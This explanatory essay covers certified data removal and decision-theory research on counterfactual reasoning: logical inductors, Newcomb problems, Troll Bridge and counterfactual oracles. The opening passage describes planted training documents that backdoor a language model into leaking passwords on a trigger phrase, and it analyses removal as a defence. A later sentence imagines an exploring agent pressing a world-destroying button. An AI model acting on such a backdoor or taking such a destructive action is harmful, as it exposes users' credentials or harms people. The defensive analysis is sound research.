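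Even for personal data, a certificate covers only what the deleted record itself contributed. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has learned from many people similar to the person who asked for deletion. Given that person's address and age, the model may still guess their health correctly, as in the earlier example of Mary the smoker. A company that wanted to prevent such guesses would have to restrict the model's outputs.

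The clearest safety use of certified removal is for poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker plants 200 documents that teach a model to leak passwords whenever a prompt contains a certain meaningless phrase. Nothing else in the training data connects the phrase with passwords, so a model retrained without the documents would almost never leak them in response to it. If the retrained model did so with a probability of 0.1%, a certificate with ε = 1 for all 200 documents would limit the updated model's probability to about 0.3%. This requires the developer to find all the poisoned documents. If 50 of them stay in the retain set, the retrained model learns from them too, so the certificate can be valid even if the updated model still leaks passwords.

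## Can an agent judge actions it will not take by keeping its own choice out of its evidence?

An agent that compares actions has to estimate what each would lead to, including the ones it will reject. This is hard for an agent that can predict its own choice, because it knows that the other actions won't happen. In February 2018, a decision theory researcher proposed that the agent treat its choice like a private record and, when it imagines another action, use only evidence that doesn't reveal that choice. The researcher later retracted the proposal. There are several ways to keep the choice out of the evidence, and some lead to absurd predictions.

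### Conditioning on something false

A common way to score an action is by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. With A for the action and U for the payoff (utility), this is

E[U | A = a] = Σ u · Pr[U = u and A = a] / Pr[A = a].

If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this a basic defect of the approach.

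The problem remains if the agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each action leads to. Suppose it first proves the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true. The second half is true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the misleading proof exists, and an agent that finds it first takes the $5.

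A little uncertainty doesn't help much. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Soares and Fallenstein warn that uncertainty can also introduce misleading correlations. If the agent would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray hit its hardware, its estimate for taking the $10 describes a world in which it is malfunctioning.

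In functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose such a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a", which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. But it would still have to decide which of its other beliefs would be true of such an agent, and the 2018 proposal tried to answer that question.

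### Beliefs that improve with computing time

The proposal relies on the agent having to work out its choice, so early in its reasoning it doesn't yet know what it will choose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of everything that follows from the same axioms.

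A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities each day. They work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices must not allow any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% when n is too large for it to calculate the digit. If it kept giving 30%, a simple trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling those shares.

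Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists. Each day, it combines a growing collection of traders into one and searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the prices.

The inductor can also handle statements about itself, such as "On day k, the price of this sentence is below 2 cents." If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles very close to 2 cents. On day k the sentence is as uncertain as an event with a 2% chance, but on a later day the inductor can look up the exact price and determine whether the sentence was true.

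The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and nobody can compute in general how long its beliefs take to become accurate. It also has no guarantee about what it believes would follow if a statement it has refuted were true. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if it were false. Now any statement follows from its being false. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the inductor's beliefs from before such a proof to be reasonable, but they have not proved this.

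### When more computing power loses money

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In Gary Drescher's variant, Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

The 2018 proposal models both with one logical inductor. The agent decides with the beliefs of day n, written Pₙ, and the predictor has those of the day before. If A = 1 means taking one box and A = 2 means taking both, the payoff is

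U = 10⁶ · Pₙ₋₁(A = 1) + 10³ · [A = 2],

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. On day n, the agent can calculate the first term, which it can no longer change, so taking both boxes always seems to gain $1,000. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning. An agent that follows it gets $1,000, while one that reliably takes one box gets $1,000,000.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows that, for proof-searching agents, the outcome depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms and which can search longer proofs. In one case, the agent uses set theory, which has the stronger axioms, but searches only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches all proofs in ordinary arithmetic. The agent can prove that arithmetic is sound, and therefore that the predictor will predict its choice correctly, so it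 takes one box and gets the million. If they swap proof methods, the agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. A commenter on the post objects that this second agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be reasonable for it.

### Exploring at random, then exploring early

An agent can avoid dividing by zero if it sometimes explores, or picks an action at random. Suppose it explores 2% of the time, choosing each action equally often, and otherwise takes one box. The predictor then gives one box a probability of 99%, and the agent gets $990,000 when it takes one box. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so when the agent takes both boxes, it gets $991,000. It concludes that taking both is better and switches. The predictor's probability for one box falls to 1%, and the agent gets $11,000.

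The proposal therefore moves exploration to a much earlier day k. The agent explores if the sentence about the 2-cent price turns out to be true, and a similar sentence with a price near 50 cents determines which action it takes. Both sentences are still uncertain on day k, but by day n − 1 the predictor knows whether they are true and can foresee exactly when and how the agent will explore. An agent that explores by taking both boxes therefore gets $1,000, and one that explores by taking one box gets $1,000,000.

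The agent now judges any action it is almost certain not to take by the estimate from day k, conditional on exploring. It judges the action it expects to take by its beliefs on day n. Taking one box is then stable, because the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. But the agent ignores everything it has learned since day k when it evaluates the alternative.

### A fact that early beliefs miss

To show what this costs, the proposal adds a bonus of $1,000,000 for taking both boxes when a certain fact X is true:

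U = 10⁶ · Pₙ₋₁(A = 1) + 10³ · [A = 2] + 10⁶ · [A = 2 and X].

X is another sentence about its own price. The predictor gives it a probability of 50%, but the agent knows on day n whether it is true. Ignoring the rare exploration, always taking one box pays $1,000,000, and always taking both boxes pays $501,000 on average. An agent that takes both boxes only when X is true gets either $1,501,000 or $500,000, which averages $1,000,500, so this is the best policy.

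Suppose X is false and the agent is about to take one box, for $500,000. Its estimate for taking both boxes uses its early beliefs, from day k, so it includes half the bonus and comes to $501,000. The agent therefore switches to taking both boxes, even though it knows there is no bonus.

The remedy is to split the early estimate into one part for each value of X:

Eₖ[U | A = a, exploring] = Σ Eₖ[U | A = a, exploring, X = x] · Pₖ(X = x | exploring).

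This is correct as long as X is independent of the action the agent takes when it explores. The agent then replaces the last factor with its day-n probability for X. It uses its early beliefs to predict what each action would lead to and its late beliefs to judge how likely X is. The table assumes the agent plans to follow the best policy.

| Fact X | Beliefs about the action not planned | Estimate for one box | Estimate for both boxes | Resulting choice |
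|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Early only | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both |
| False | Early and late combined | $500,000 | $1,000 | One |
| True | Early only | $1,000,000 | $1,501,000 | Both |
| True | Early and late combined | $1,000,000 | $1,501,000 | Both |

### Building evidence that does not reveal the choice

The substitution gives biased estimates if X is related to the exploratory action. If X revealed the action completely, the agent would be back to conditioning on something it knows to be false. The proposal therefore replaces X with a variable Y that is independent of the action but preserves as much information about X as possible. The estimate becomes

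Eₙ[U | A = a] = Σ Eₖ[U | A = a, exploring, Y = y] · Pₙ(Y = y).

For example, suppose that on day k, given exploration, X has a 60% chance of being true if the agent takes one box and an 80% chance if it takes both. The construction repeatedly takes the smallest group of cases left under either action and matches it with an equally large group under the other:

1. The smallest group is the 20% of two-box cases in which X is false. Match it with half of the one-box cases in which X is false, which are also 20%.
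2. The smallest group left is the other half of those one-box cases. All the remaining two-box cases have X true, so match it with 20% of them.
3. In the remaining 60% under each action, X is true.

Each match becomes one value of Y.

| Value of Y | X if the agent takes one box | X if it takes both | Probability under either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| False either way | False | False | 20% |
| True only with both boxes | False | True | 20% |
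| True either way | True | True | 60% |

Y has the same probabilities under both actions, so learning Y reveals nothing about the choice. Y and the action together determine X. Splitting a group requires randomness, which again comes from sentences about their own prices.

Suppose the agent learns that X is false and plans to take one box. Unless it can also work out how the split turned out, the first two values of Y are equally likely. So if it took both boxes, X would have a 50% chance of being true, compared with 80% under the early beliefs alone.

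The proposal describes Y as a function of X and independent randomness, but its construction of Y also uses the action. This is unavoidable in the example because, when X has only two values and its probabilities depend on the action, a noisy version of X made without using the action can be independent of the action only if it is pure noise.

### Is this differential privacy?

The author called the task a differential privacy problem in which the unit to hide is the agent's choice, and it must be hidden from the agent itself. The condition is stricter than differential privacy usually is, because it requires Pr[Y = y | A = a] to be exactly the same for every action a, which corresponds to ε = δ = 0.

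In ordinary DP, ε = 0 makes the output useless because every record is private. Here only the choice is private, so Y can still contain a lot of information about X. This setup is closer to perfect information-theoretic privacy, in which an output reveals nothing about one secret and as much as possible about everything else.

Another difference is that the independence holds only under the agent's beliefs on day k. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) distinguishes what an observer can infer about a record from the effect of changing that record. The inference depends on how the records are related, but DP limits the effect without assuming that the records are independent. The 2018 construction is about inference, so if the agent's day-k beliefs about how X and A are related are wrong, the evidence could still contain information about the agent's choice.

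The proposal has no version with ε above zero, but the definition of DP suggests how one would work. Y could be more likely under one action than another, by a factor of at most e^ε. In the example, X is false in 40% of one-box cases and 20% of two-box cases, so the agent could use X at ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. It would keep more information, but its early estimates could be off by a factor of up to two when payoffs are non-negative. That error is large for a problem that compares $500,000 with $501,000. To keep the error below that difference, ε would have to be under about 0.002, and the leaks from several facts would add up by composition. The failure allowance δ would have to stay at zero, since otherwise some rare value of Y could reveal the action completely and cause the division by zero again.

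### Why the author retracted it

The author later added a note saying that the article had major flaws. One is that the construction maximised the mutual information between X and Y when the action is known, while the theorem and the examples need Y to be informative about X without knowledge of the action.

In the problem with the bonus, one candidate for Y is X itself. Another is the statement M, "X is true exactly when the agent takes both boxes". During exploration, both are independent of the action. Both also determine X once the action is known, so the original rule doesn't distinguish between them. But if the action is not known, M gives no information about X.

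Suppose X is false and the agent plans to take one box, so M is true. If the agent keeps M fixed while it imagines taking both boxes, X has to become true, and its estimate for taking both boxes rises from $1,000 to $1,001,000. The agent takes both boxes because it believes that doing so would change a mathematical fact.

The matching procedure has the same freedom. In the first step of the 60% and 80% example, it could have matched the two-box cases in which X is false with one-box cases in which X is true. Y would still contain 0.85 bits of information about X given the action, but the information without the action would fall from 0.68 bits to 0.28.

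The other flaw is that the result depends heavily on the choice of X. Including many facts in X doesn't solve this, though the author had hoped it would. Suppose the list includes both X and M. Together they reveal the action, so Y can keep only one of them. Each contains exactly one bit of information about the list, so even the corrected rule gives no reason to prefer X. The designer has to decide in advance which facts would stay the same if the agent acted differently, which is what the construction was supposed to determine.

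Even without these flaws, the theorem would have guaranteed only that, for each problem in a broad class, some logical inductor lets the agent do about as well as the best single action. In the example with the bonus, that means $1,000,000 instead of $1,000,500. The proof also gave one trader enough money to make the inductor predict that the agent would take that action, and the agent then took it because of the prediction. The designer still had to supply Y and a suitable day k.

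### Choosing the counterfactual that pays best

The ambiguity also appears outside mathematics. Suppose you guess heads and a hidden coin turns out to be tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still be tails. But someone who holds fixed that the guess was wrong concludes that the coin would have been heads. A further 2018 post by the privacy proposal's author calls both answers thin counterfactuals, because both are consistent with the probabilities. A thick counterfactual is consistent with them and is also the right answer. For coins, knowledge of cause and effect is enough to identify the thick counterfactual, but nobody had formalised an equivalent for mathematical facts.

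The replacement of September 2018 lets the agent choose among thin counterfactuals by how much they would earn. It uses a theoretical device from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, who wanted a game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the environment. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. With its help, an agent can have accurate beliefs about an environment that contains the agent. Each decision then works as follows:

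1. The environment chooses a hidden state at random and decides whether the agent will explore.
2. The agent receives an observation that encodes both. It can work out whether it is exploring, but it doesn't know which observations belong to the same hidden state.
3. The agent reports an expected payoff for every action. The environment carries out the action with the highest estimate, unless the agent is exploring.
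4. The payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state.

Suppose the hidden state is whether a prize is in the left or the right box, and the agent sees a red light that appears only when it is not exploring. To judge the box it won't open, it needs to know which light seen during exploration indicates the same prize location. Each way of matching the lights is a thin counterfactual. The agent calculates from its prior beliefs how much it would earn with each matching and uses the best one. It then infers the hidden state from the light, forgets the light, and evaluates each action given that state. Exploration is independent of the hidden state, so no action has zero probability.

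The post proves that the agent's estimate for the action it actually takes is usually accurate. When the agent isn't exploring, the error is less than

4U√ε

with a probability of at least 1 − √ε. Here U is the largest possible payoff, and ε is the chance of exploring instead of a privacy parameter. At ε = 1%, the estimate can be wrong by 40% of the largest payoff, even in the 90% of cases that the bound covers. With a maximum of $1,000,000, limiting the error to $1,000 would require exploring only once in 16 million decisions.

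According to a second theorem, the agent earns as much as any agent could in this setting. However, the proof treats the agent's estimates as equal to its actual payoffs, while the first theorem shows only that they are usually close, so the result is safer to read as approximate.

### Troll Bridge and counterfactual mugging

The replacement still fails on two standard test problems, as its author acknowledged. One is Troll Bridge, in which crossing a bridge is worth +10 and staying behind is worth 0. But if the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning, such as an inconsistent logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if its reasoning were faulty, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can turn this argument into an actual proof that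 crossing leads to −10, as with the $5 and $10, so it never crosses.

The replacement can't represent this problem because its payoffs depend only on the action and the hidden state, not on why the agent acted. The author thought the agent would avoid crossing in a modified version where the troll punishes exploration. Exploring on every day of a logical inductor might help, though the author had not worked this out, because a troll that punishes exploration on one day would leave the previous day's exploration unharmed.

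In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses $100, so the replacement agent refuses. The author counted this as a failure. Keeping the choice out of the evidence doesn't help here, because the agent refuses because of what it has learned about the coin. To pay, it would have to judge its policy as if it had not yet seen the result.

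### Coherence conditions

Abram Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggests that the search for one correct procedure was a mistake. Probability theory requires only that beliefs fit together, for example that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and leaves open what anyone should believe about a given question. On this view, counterfactuals are also subjective and need only satisfy coherence conditions. A basic condition is that an agent's counterfactual belief about an action must match what happens if the agent takes that action.

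Demski rejects the most permissive version of this view, in which almost any further belief is acceptable. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, he argues, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The permissive version can also prevent learning. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1, an agent might believe that the contents of the closed box don't depend on its choice. If it takes one box and receives $10, it will believe that taking both would have paid $11. Because it never observes the result of the action it didn't take, it can hold this belief forever, and traders who correctly bet on $1 lose their money. One possible remedy is to refund all bets about actions that the agent doesn't take.

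He therefore wants counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in reality, but not necessarily inside a hypothetical argument. This would solve Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent expects +10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally. Under the hypothesis that it has proved crossing is bad, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at +10. The agent would then cross for a good reason even under that hypothesis, so the argument fails and the agent never proves that crossing is bad.

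Demski had not built an agent that works this way, and he says none of his proposals handles counterfactual mugging. The privacy construction and its replacement both force the agent to explore. Demski also objects to this, because such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would prefer that it explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk.

No later work appears to have revived the privacy construction. A related design for question-answering AI systems, the counterfactual oracle, relies on a physical set-up instead. Its operators sometimes erase a prediction before anyone reads it, and the system always predicts what will happen if they do. If no information leaks, the outcome after an erasure can't depend on the prediction, so nobody has to calculate which evidence is safe to use.
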